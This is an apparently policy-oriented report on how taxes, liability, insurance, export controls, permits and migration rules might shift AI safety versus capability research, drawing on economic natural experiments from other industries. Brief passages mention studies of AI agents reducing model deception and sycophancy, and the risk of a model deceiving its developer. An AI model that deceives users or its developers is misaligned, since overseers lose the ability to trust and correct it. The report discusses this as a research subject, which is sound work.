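Many capability researchers work outside the country where they grew up. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth of these researchers in 2022, 38 percent of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Where someone took their first degree only approximates their nationality and doesn't show whether they need a visa. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for safety researchers, so we can't tell which group a visa restriction would affect more.

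People who leave capability research may be easier to replace. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result, so the measure relies on AI's judgment of its own usefulness. IT之家 reports that AI did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

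This labour requires chips. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of research compute in the July week, twice the share for safety (some work may count towards both). A company could therefore replace lost staff with agents only if it had chips to spare.

### Who pays for outside safety research

Safety and capability researchers at AI companies both rely on the companies' revenue and investors. Nonprofit safety groups rely on a small number of donors, some of whom have money in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round and gave roughly $44 million to AI safety in 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early investor in Anthropic, has given more than $300 million in total with his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so nonprofits may well come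 to rely more on donors with money in AI.

These donations are small compared with a developer's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel for grants, distributed about $34 million in 2025. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, which is about $34 million every 15 hours.

A tax or liability rule that lowered the value of AI companies would make some of these donors poorer. The effect on safety research would probably be slow, since a rich donor can keep giving at the same rate after a bad year. The effect could be worse for groups counting on gifts of unsold shares. Capability research would lose money too, but a large developer has reserves. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's reserves at $131 billion and its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

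Some groups avoid taking AI companies' money but still depend on them in other ways. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But the companies supply the tokens it uses to run their models, including for its own research. Companies earn nothing from tokens they give to outsiders, so these might be among the first things they cut in a shortage.

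### Access to the newest models

Evaluators depend on the newest models more than most safety researchers do, because tests of last year's model cannot show whether this year's is dangerous. Only the developer can give them access before a release. METR has worked this way with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic also names the British and American governments' AI institutes among its outside evaluators.

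The developer can also limit what evaluators publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

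Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internal workings, which companies rarely share. Researchers outside the companies mostly study open-weight models, which anyone can download. These are often good enough for developing a method, but not for showing whether it works on the most capable systems. If a measure slowed the leading developers but not the makers of open models, the gap between their models would narrow. Outside researchers could then study systems closer to the frontier, but careless users would also have access to more capable models.

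Most of the six levers don't affect access to models, but liability might reduce it. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep outsiders from documenting its model's faults, though an insurer that wants independent tests before setting a premium would give it a reason to allow access. Nationality rules can cut access directly. In 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals, including safety researchers, from using what were then Anthropic's newest models.

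### Whether stronger models make safety work more valuable

Calero expects the best safety work to come late, because researchers will then be able to study systems close to the dangerous ones. Safety work may also be worth more with stronger models because AI can do more of it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested AI agents as researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when a method's success can be scored, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody can yet measure or that a more capable model might hide.

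AI has done much worse at deciding which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to pick the better one. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score 60 percent or higher a few times in a hundred. Greater general ability has not yet made models better judges of safety research. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

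The claim therefore looks right for solving well-defined safety problems but unproven for choosing which problems to work on. If AI helps safety research mainly by running large numbers of scored experiments, safety research will need more compute than it does now. In Gan's model, automation would then lower the safety ratio after a compute cut, bringing it closer to 1.

Capability research may also gain more from AI labour than safety research does, since much of it already has measurable scores to improve. If so, safety research will still need people to choose its problems after AI has taken over much of capability research, and a shortage of human researchers would then slow safety research more.

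| Input | Capability research | Safety research | Likely effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Most of the 94 percent of Anthropic's research compute not labelled as safety in one week of July 2026 | About 6 percent at Anthropic; far less in outside groups | Favours safety inside companies if managers protect its share; hurts outside groups if companies outbid them |
| Human researchers | Perhaps 100,000 in 2023, on a very broad definition | About 600 in technical work in 2025 | Probably hurts safety more, but nobody knows how many safety researchers need visas |
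| AI research agents | Well suited to work with clear scores | Good at reducing measurable failures, poor at judging proposals | Probably slows capability research more for now |
| Money | Revenue and investors | The same inside companies; a few donors outside, some with wealth in AI | Hurts outside safety groups most, perhaps after a lag |
| Access to the newest models | Developers have their own | Outside evaluators need the developer's permission | Hurts only safety research outside the companies |

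## Natural experiments with taxes, liability and insurance in other industries

AI companies do not publish what they cut when their costs rise. But economists have measured how companies in other industries changed their research after higher taxes, waves of lawsuits and new insurance rules. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event affected some firms and not others. Most of these studies count all research together, so they are more useful for estimating delay than a safety ratio. The exceptions are studies of fuel prices and medical scanners, which count research on cleaner or safer designs separately.

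### A higher tax on research

Until 2022, American companies could deduct all their research spending from taxable income in the year they spent it. They then had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, which in practice meant six tax returns: 10 percent in the first, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the last. SIEPR's *American innovation got slammed by the “temporary” end of a key tax* explains that Congress put the change into a 2017 law to reduce that law's cost on paper and expected to undo it before it took effect, but Congress did not do so in time.

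The new rule applied to tax years that began in 2022 or later, so public companies whose 2022 financial year ended in September, October or November had one more year under the old rule than companies whose year ended in December. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) compared the two groups in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*. Research at the two groups had followed similar trends before 2022. The rule raised the share of profits that the December companies paid in tax by about 10 percentage points, from an average of around 20 percent.

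Research spending at those companies fell by 4.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Some kinds of company, which overlap, cut much more:

| Companies | Fall in research spending |
|---|---|
| All | 4.5 percent |
| Most research-intensive third | 11.6 percent |
| Those operating only in the United States | 11.4 percent |
| Those whose operations were losing cash | 14.0 percent |
| Small, young companies likely to have trouble raising money | 26.1 percent |

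Companies with easier access to money largely kept up their research. They paid the tax by buying back fewer shares and investing less in buildings and equipment. Across the whole sample, buybacks fell by about a third and capital investment by almost a fifth.

A rich AI developer would probably protect its research budget too. But if it owns its data centers, its capital investment goes largely to chips and the buildings that house them. If it cut that investment to pay a tax, its researchers would have less compute a year or two later, even though its research budget looked untouched. This would slow safety research less than capability research if safety research needs less compute. Developers that rent their chips have less capital investment to cut and would have to find the money elsewhere, perhaps from investors.

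The study covers only the first year of the rule, when many executives still expected Congress to repeal it, so a tax that companies believed to be permanent might have a larger effect. The comparison group is also small, with 93 companies against 918. When Cowx and colleagues kept only the December companies that had reported being affected, the estimated effect was the same size but no longer statistically significant. Their estimate of the total cut among the most research-intensive companies rose from $12.2 billion in the July 2024 draft to $18.0 billion in the later one. Their figure of $41.6 billion for the whole sample is probably too high, because it applies the average cut to the average company's assets, even though large companies hold most of the assets and showed no clear cut in research.

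These data don't show whether companies spared research on safety, because Cowx and colleagues could not see which projects each company dropped. They did check whether companies with more patents, or more valuable ones, cut more than others, and found no difference. In *Bad breaks* (2025), they also report that companies reduced the number of employees working on research.

Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025 for tax years beginning after 2024 (Holtzman and Sylvia-Casimir, 2026, *OBBBA, The Research Credit, and Section 174*). Companies may also deduct their remaining research costs from earlier years over one or two years (Bloomberg Law, *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy*). Many therefore lost less than they must have feared in 2022. The reversal also lets economists test whether research that companies cut for tax reasons comes back.

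### How much research responds to its cost

Figures in the 2025 paper imply that the elasticity of research with respect to its cost is about −1. In the paper's example, a company that spends $304 million on research would have saved $63.8 million in tax under the old rule. Under the new rule it eventually saves the same amount, but the delay reduces the value of the saving to $53.0 million. The after-tax cost of its research therefore rises by 4.5 percent, from $240.2 million to $251.0 million. The average company cut its research by the same percentage.

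The same calculation gives −2.6 for the most research-intensive companies, but it probably understates how much their costs rose. The example discounts future savings at about 8 percent a year. A company that can raise money only at 20 percent would value the delayed saving at about $42 million, and its research would become 9 percent more expensive. Many research-intensive companies also needed the cash immediately.

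An older estimate suggests that companies respond slowly to changes in the cost of research. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002), by Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen, compared nine rich countries that changed their tax treatment of research at different times. A 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised the amount companies did by only about 1 percent at first, but by almost 10 percent in the long run. One likely reason for the delay is that at least half of research spending usually pays for scientists and engineers, and a company that lays them off loses what they know.

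Suppose a tax makes an AI developer's research 10 percent more expensive, and its progress is proportional to the amount of research it does. A milestone 24 months away would be delayed by about a week using the short-run estimate, or 2.7 months using the long-run estimate. Both figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because developers would drop their least promising experiments first. AI developers may adjust faster than most companies because they spend so much on compute, which they can move between projects without laying anyone off, but they have often committed to buying that compute years in advance.

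### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

A tax can also change what kind of research companies do. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) sorts car patents into "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and "dirty" ones, for combustion engines. Fuel prices, including tax, differ between countries, and car companies differ in how much they depend on each country, so the economists could compare companies that faced higher fuel prices with companies that faced lower ones in the same years.

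When fuel prices were 10 percent higher, companies produced about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. If safety research responded like clean patents and capability research like dirty ones, the ratio of safety to capability research would be multiplied by 1.10 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.17. Companies also tended to continue their earlier work, so those with a long history in combustion engines were slower to switch.

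Fuel taxes have this effect because drivers of electric cars do not pay them. A compute tax, however, would also apply to safety research. A closer equivalent would be a tax or insurance premium that fell when a developer could show that its model was safer. The analogy would still be imperfect, because an electric car replaces one with a combustion engine, whereas most safety research makes a capable model easier to sell or use. A discount for safety could therefore lead a developer to do more capabilities research as well as more safety research.

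### Manufacturers with high and low liability costs

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied liability costs and research at large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At their average level, liability costs were associated with 15 percent more research spending relative to sales. The relationship was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, which makes sense if companies were trying to design products that would attract fewer lawsuits. Very high liability costs were associated with less research.

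Viscusi and Moore compared companies that differed in many ways, so their study was not a natural experiment, and inventive companies may attract more lawsuits. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012), Viscusi himself says that cause and effect are hard to separate. He reports that industries with high rates of patenting and technological change also have high liability costs, and suspects that courts are biased against novel products. Later work by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo uses a better comparison and supports the part of the finding that links higher liability to more invention. After some American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, inventors there patented fewer medical devices.

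If AI developers responded in the same way, moderate liability would increase their total research. Some of the increase would go to safety, but it might also bring milestones earlier instead of delaying them. Liability would have to become quite expensive before it slowed research overall. At that point, according to Viscusi, companies often prefer to withdraw a product or not develop it.

### Suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

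In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 and became judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay damages. Patients therefore sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could pay.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, report that DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. Makers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont and several other suppliers stopped selling to manufacturers of permanent implants. In an industry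 survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of the others demanded that the buyer promise to cover their legal costs and prove it had enough insurance to do so.

Galasso and Luo used this as a natural experiment, comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because patients' fears could have directly reduced demand for them. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. Implant patents then fell by 36 percent relative to the level expected from the trend in other devices. The gap grew each year as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

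Several checks suggest that the missing materials were responsible. Patents by American companies fell relative to those of foreign companies, which faced the same courts when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Companies that moved their research from implants to other devices could account for at most 17 percent of the effect. Patents for the plastics did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of their market.

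The paper explains the suppliers' behaviour with a simple model. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and demand for it falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $1 a unit. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging 50 cents. If it expects each unit to cost it 20 cents in lawsuits, it charges 60 cents and sells a fifth less. If it expects lawsuits to cost more than $1 a unit, no price is profitable and it leaves the market. Device research falls gradually as liability rises and stops when the supplier leaves.

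If capability research slowed by the same 36 percent, a milestone 24 months away would arrive 13.5 months late. But the loss of materials seems unlikely to have favoured safety. The fall affected large and small companies, and both valuable and minor patents. Galasso and Luo did not count safety patents separately, but an engineer needs plastic to develop a safer heart valve just as much as a cheaper one.

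In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from most liability for implants they had not designed or made. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. It did not rise above its expected level to make up for the lost years, so companies had not merely postponed their inventions. This is evidence against a strong overhang, at least in this industry. It also suggests that a mistaken liability rule can keep slowing research for years after its repeal.

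AI developers are unlikely to lose their chip suppliers in this way, because chipmakers earn a great deal from them. Safety researchers may be more likely to lose suppliers. A cloud company that earns a few thousand dollars from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities could decide, as DuPont did, that the customer is not worth the legal risk.

### Scanner makers that developed safer designs

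In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. CT scanners combine many X-rays into a detailed picture, and a better picture usually requires more radiation. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on radiation in medicine over two years.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, measured how manufacturers responded. They compared eight categories of patents for reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and dose control, with 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of equipment, from 2005 to 2015. After 2010, each safety category gained 1.78 more patents a year than expected, an increase of about 110 percent on a base of 1.63. Patenting of other features stayed roughly flat.

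These results come closer to a safety ratio than any others here. Safety research roughly doubled and other research did not slow, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2 with no delay. The figure is imprecise because the eight categories together gained only about 14 patents a year. Manufacturers might also have moved researchers from other features to safety, which would exaggerate the difference. When Galasso and Luo used other kinds of medical device for comparison, the increase was between 56 and 87 percent. It was 36 percent when they left out companies that held patents in both groups. The response also took time, and the difference from earlier years did not become statistically significant until 2013.

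Manufacturers first made easy improvements, such as alerts that warn staff about unusually high doses. They also returned to an old method of constructing images that allows much lower doses but is slower and reduces image quality. Applications to sell new radiation scanners in the United States rose by about 30 percent compared with other devices, mainly because of products that advertised safety features.

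No liability rule changed, and the Food and Drug Administration concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. The pressure came from customers, as doctors ordered fewer high-dose scans and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Publicity therefore put the kind of pressure on manufacturers that a liability rule is supposed to, but only because buyers cared about the danger and could choose something safer.

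### Why fear of harm had opposite effects

DuPont could do little to make jaw implants safer because it did not design them or choose the patients. It could also give up the business at almost no cost. Scanner manufacturers, by contrast, controlled the design, depended on the market and had customers willing to pay for a lower radiation dose, so making scanners safer was a better response to public fear than leaving the market.

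Safer designs also have to be possible. In Galasso and Luo's theory, greater fear makes riskier products less profitable and safer ones more so, which moves research towards safety. Total research increases if existing products are much less safe than science allows. If they are already about as safe as engineers can make them, companies abandon risky projects without finding enough safe ones to replace them, and total research falls. Viscusi and Moore's results fit this explanation, since at moderate liability costs, fixing a product often costs a company less than giving it up.

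Frontier developers resemble the scanner makers because AI is their main business and they control how their models work. They would probably respond to moderate liability by doing more safety research. It is less certain that this research would reduce the most serious risks, because developers would have most reason to reduce the failures that customers notice. A hospital can compare two scanners by their radiation dose, but a buyer has no comparable number for the chance that a model will deceive its developer.

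Liability may also delay releases without delaying research. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) followed leading medical device companies through lawsuits. Companies that were sued and their competitors launched fewer new products of the kind involved. Launches of other kinds of device did not fall, and the companies did not patent less. For AI, this supports the earlier suspicion that lawsuits would delay public releases more than capability milestones inside the companies.

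### Companies that avoid studying their own risks

Liability may discourage companies from evaluating the risks of their products. Viscusi argues that American juries punish companies for having studied a risk and decided to accept it. Chrysler, for example, analysed a door latch on its minivan and concluded that it did not need a change that would have cost $100,000 for new tools and 50 cents per vehicle. After a fatal accident, the plaintiff's lawyers used this analysis as evidence that executives had coldly put a price on lives, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages.

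Viscusi also tested this with mock juries. In his experiment, a company used the same method as the government's road safety agency and placed the same value on each life. Jurors still awarded punitive damages, and doing the analysis made the company worse off.

The evidence is partly experimental, and Viscusi is a long-standing critic of punitive damages, but the incentive is still worrying. An AI developer that tests its model, finds dangerous behaviour and releases the model anyway has created strong evidence for a plaintiff. It could respond by making the model safer, or by testing less and recording less. A liability law that favoured safety research would have to protect developers who looked for problems, or punish those who did not.

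Courts may discourage unfamiliar safety methods too. Viscusi asked a group of state judges which of two drugs a company should sell. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been between zero and one in 50,000. Fifty-seven percent of the judges preferred the old drug, and explained that people blame a company less for a familiar risk. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might prefer a standard safety technique to a new one that was probably better.

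### Capped liability for nuclear power

Insurance rules can help a dangerous industry grow. In the 1950s, American utilities hesitated to build nuclear plants because one accident could have bankrupted them. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per plant, but Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident it considered could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. It required operators of large plants to buy the private cover, added up to $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8 percent of Brookhaven's highest estimate.

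The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), accepting a lower court's finding that the company would probably not have completed its plants without the Act. That finding is good evidence that the law mattered, but it was based on testimony rather than a comparison. Many other countries that built nuclear plants also capped liability, so economists have no obvious group of countries without a cap to compare with the United States.

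Congress changed the arrangement in 1975 so that the industry would gradually take over the government's share. If an accident now causes more damage than the plant's own $500 million policy covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to worry about one another's safety, much as AI developers would under Lawfare's proposal for shared residual liability.

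After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. The industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. Safety records later improved, but the government tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

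For AI, a liability cap matters more than a requirement to insure. A law that made developers buy insurance but capped their total liability could speed up AI development, because investors would know the most a company could lose. Its effect on safety would depend on whether the insurers and the other developers had enough at stake to insist on precautions.

An insurance requirement without a cap has the opposite risk, because insurers can stop selling. In *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* (1991), Viscusi describes how American liability cover became scarce in the 1980s, and mentions reports of day-care centers and municipal playgrounds that could not obtain it. Insurers were responding to losses, interest rates and unpredictable courts. Accident rates in general were falling, and nothing suggests that playgrounds had become more dangerous. If AI developers were required to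 carry insurance, such a shortage would act as a temporary ban on training, however safe their models were.

### Whether insurers reduce risk

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that insurers can be well placed to regulate risk. Insurers collect claims data from many customers, so they can learn which precautions work. Government inspectors may have less information, and they do not lose money when they misjudge a risk.

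American owners of underground fuel tanks, such as petrol stations, must show that they can pay to clean up leaks. Many states created public funds to cover these costs, usually for a fee that did not depend on the risk. Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan with leaks where owners could still rely on a public fund. It found that the switch to private insurance reduced the number of leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Because the study compared two forms of cover, it does not show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been.

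Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have neither the information nor the incentive to make their customers safer. If an insurer pays for research into preventing losses, its competitors may copy the results. An insurer can also protect itself more cheaply by excluding a risk from the policy or limiting how much it will pay.

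Directors' liability insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's directors. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers in the business. They found that insurers tried to charge riskier companies more, but the price differences were too small to change how most companies behaved. Insurers also did almost nothing to monitor directors once they had sold a policy.

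An insurer can check a fuel tank's age, material and leak detector, and can learn from leaks in thousands of similar tanks. Directors' honesty is much harder to inspect. There are few AI developers, and the disasters that matter most have not happened, so an insurer would have to base its first premiums largely on evaluations, without yet knowing how well their results predict losses.

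## Natural experiments with export controls, permits and migration in other fields

Export controls, building permits and immigration rules restrict supply, so the people affected often look abroad for what they need. A restriction can therefore slow work a lot where it applies but hardly slow the technology worldwide. Past cases allow rough estimates of both effects. As with taxes and lawsuits, most of the data do not separate safety research from other research, but American limits on encryption directly restricted a protective technology.

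### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition until late 1996, partly because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Strict export limits continued until January 2000. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken the versions they sold abroad. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to most foreigners. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in eight days, mostly using ordinary workstations.

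Foreign users of American browsers therefore waited about five years for protection that Americans already had. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it sooner, because the mathematics was public and foreign programmers wrote their own products. Supporters of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, legally exported its source code as printed books and scanned the pages in Europe. The limits did little to delay the development of strong encryption, but they delayed its use by ordinary people, who used whatever encryption came with their browser.

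The weak versions also outlasted the rules. Many websites and browsers still supported them in 2015, when Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a connection use a weak export key. By then, breaking such a key cost about $100 in rented computing. Americans were vulnerable too, and one of the affected websites belonged to the National Security Agency.

Something similar could happen if export rules covered tools for testing or monitoring AI models, perhaps because the same tools help people find dangerous abilities. A small safety group abroad might then have to go without them, while a well-funded foreign developer could build its own.

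### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. An insurance broker would not insure further launches until the Chinese launch company reported on the cause, so the company set up a review committee and invited engineers from the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) recounts that the American government later fined both companies heavily over their help with this and an earlier failure. The government feared that they had also helped China improve its ballistic missiles, and Congress moved commercial satellites back onto the munitions list from March 1999, which made the rules for exporting them much stricter.

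The engineers wanted to stop rockets from crashing, but a missile program could use the same findings. AI safety research has this problem too. If a developer explained to a foreign competitor why the competitor's models kept deceiving users, those models would become safer, and probably more useful.

American satellite makers lost a lot of business after 1999. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) gives the American share of world revenue. Mowry (2000) gives the American share of new contracts in *Common Ground*, a column written from the industry's point of view. The Space Review gives a third set of figures.

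| Measure | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63 percent (1996–98) | 41 percent (2002–05) |
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75 percent (1995–99) | 38 percent (January to July 2000) |
| The Space Review's average market share | 83 percent (before 1999) | 50 percent (after 1999) |

Hoffner doubts that the rules caused most of this. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue for 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also on the munitions list. The dot-com crash then bankrupted several American space companies. By 2009 the American share was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent, although the strict rules still applied. The State Department also blamed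 foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

Mowry's figures count contracts, so the lag doesn't affect them, and they mostly predate the worst of the telecoms bust. They cover only seven months after the change, but they suggest that American companies did lose some orders at first because of the rules. The companies seem to have won the business back within about a decade.

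There is little sign that satellite technology itself slowed down. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) surveyed 202 American space companies and business units. The government had denied fewer than 1 percent of their applications for munitions licenses, but they reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, mainly because licensing was slow. Agreements to share technical help with foreigners took more than three months to approve on average. Even if waiting for one agreement held up an entire three-year satellite project, the delay would be about 8 percent, and a customer in a hurry could buy from Europe. Meanwhile, the companies' research spending grew by 8 percent a year. Smaller suppliers struggled most with the cost of compliance, and small AI safety groups could have the same problem under similar rules.

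The rules mainly targeted China, but how much they slowed it is unknown. Hoffner recommends studying this and points out that China launched its first navigation satellite in 2000.

### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

More recent American controls stop companies from selling certain advanced technologies to selected Chinese firms. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that American suppliers stopped selling to these firms, as the government intended, but struggled to find new customers at home or in friendly countries. Together the suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the controls impose large costs on the companies that make the technologies the government wants to protect.

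*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, an earlier version of the paper, found that suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. An AI control could likewise hurt universities and safety groups that it was not aimed at, if sellers found it easier to avoid a whole country than to check each buyer.

These figures measure sellers' losses, not how much research their Chinese customers had to postpone. That depends partly on whether anyone else would sell to them. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in the semiconductor trade between America and China, and estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain about $62 billion combined, and companies in mainland China $9 billion. Long's think tank wants export controls kept to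 a minimum, and her scenario goes well beyond any actual policy. Still, the estimates show why a country that wants to delay a competitor needs other suppliers to join in.

A chipmaker that loses foreign customers may also have less money for research, which would slow the development of future hardware for everyone. But AI chips are unusual because American developers want more of them than they can get. A chip that cannot be sold to China may go to one of those developers instead, which would speed up the leading country's research.

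### Nuclear plants in the United States

American reactors that started operating around 1970 had usually taken about five years to build, while those finished in the late 1980s had usually taken more than ten. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs were falling quickly and construction was accelerating until the late 1960s and 1970s, when costs began to rise fast and construction stalled.

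*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) concludes that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear technology. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and in some places and periods they fell. This leaves American rules, management and economic conditions as the likely causes of the American increase, rather than the inevitable discovery of engineering problems.

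Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the data are selective and leave out interest. Interest matters a great deal here because it grows with construction time. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over five years and borrows at 8 percent, interest adds about 22 percent to the cost of the plant. Over ten years, it adds about 51 percent. A rule that stretched construction from five years to ten would therefore make each plant about a quarter more expensive, even if it required no extra steel or labor.

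Regulation explains only part of the increase. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) broke down the cost of American plants by component and cause. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. The containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only some of that. Later plants of a given design also cost more than the first, although repeating a job usually makes it cheaper.

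These categories overlap, because a new safety rule can force engineers to redraw plans while expensive workers and supervisors wait, so an exact share for regulation would mean little. Utilities also postponed some plants in the 1970s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates rose.

The Three Mile Island accident made things worse in 1979, when about a third of the American nuclear fleet was under construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of Lovering's co-authors, describes how delays and costs then rose sharply. But in Lang's data, the turning point came years before the accident, so the accident cannot be the main cause of the whole increase.

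The new rules probably improved safety to some extent. After Three Mile Island, operators improved their training, control rooms and emergency procedures. But they could make many of these changes at plants that were already running, so the changes did not depend on new plants taking ten years to build. Leaving a reactor half-built while it waits for revised drawings improves safety only if someone uses the time to learn something.

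The delays also caused deaths, because utilities burned more coal and gas. Lang estimates that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if its early progress had continued. This upper limit assumes that costs would have kept falling at the early rate for decades, which is hard to believe. Even a much smaller number would be large compared with the known death toll from nuclear accidents.

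For a government that wants to delay AI, nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent here, since permits and rules helped add five years or more to the time each plant took. But a country has to generate most of its electricity near the people who use it. An American AI company could train its models in data centers in France or South Korea, so a permit rule in one country would probably delay AI much less than such rules delayed nuclear power.

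### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. During World War II, Allied bombs destroyed parts of many of these universities. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) uses both events to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings and equipment.

A department's output initially fell by 0.2 standard deviations when it lost 10 percent of its scientific talent, and by 0.05 when it lost 10 percent of its facilities to bombing. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of talent still reduced their output in the long run.

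This seems to contradict the simulations of AI research, in which losing a fifth of experiment compute slows research more than losing a fifth of the coders. The results probably differ because few scientists in the 1930s depended on equipment as heavily as AI researchers depend on chips. Waldinger's result about persistence may apply better to AI, since chips are easier to replace than a team that has settled elsewhere.

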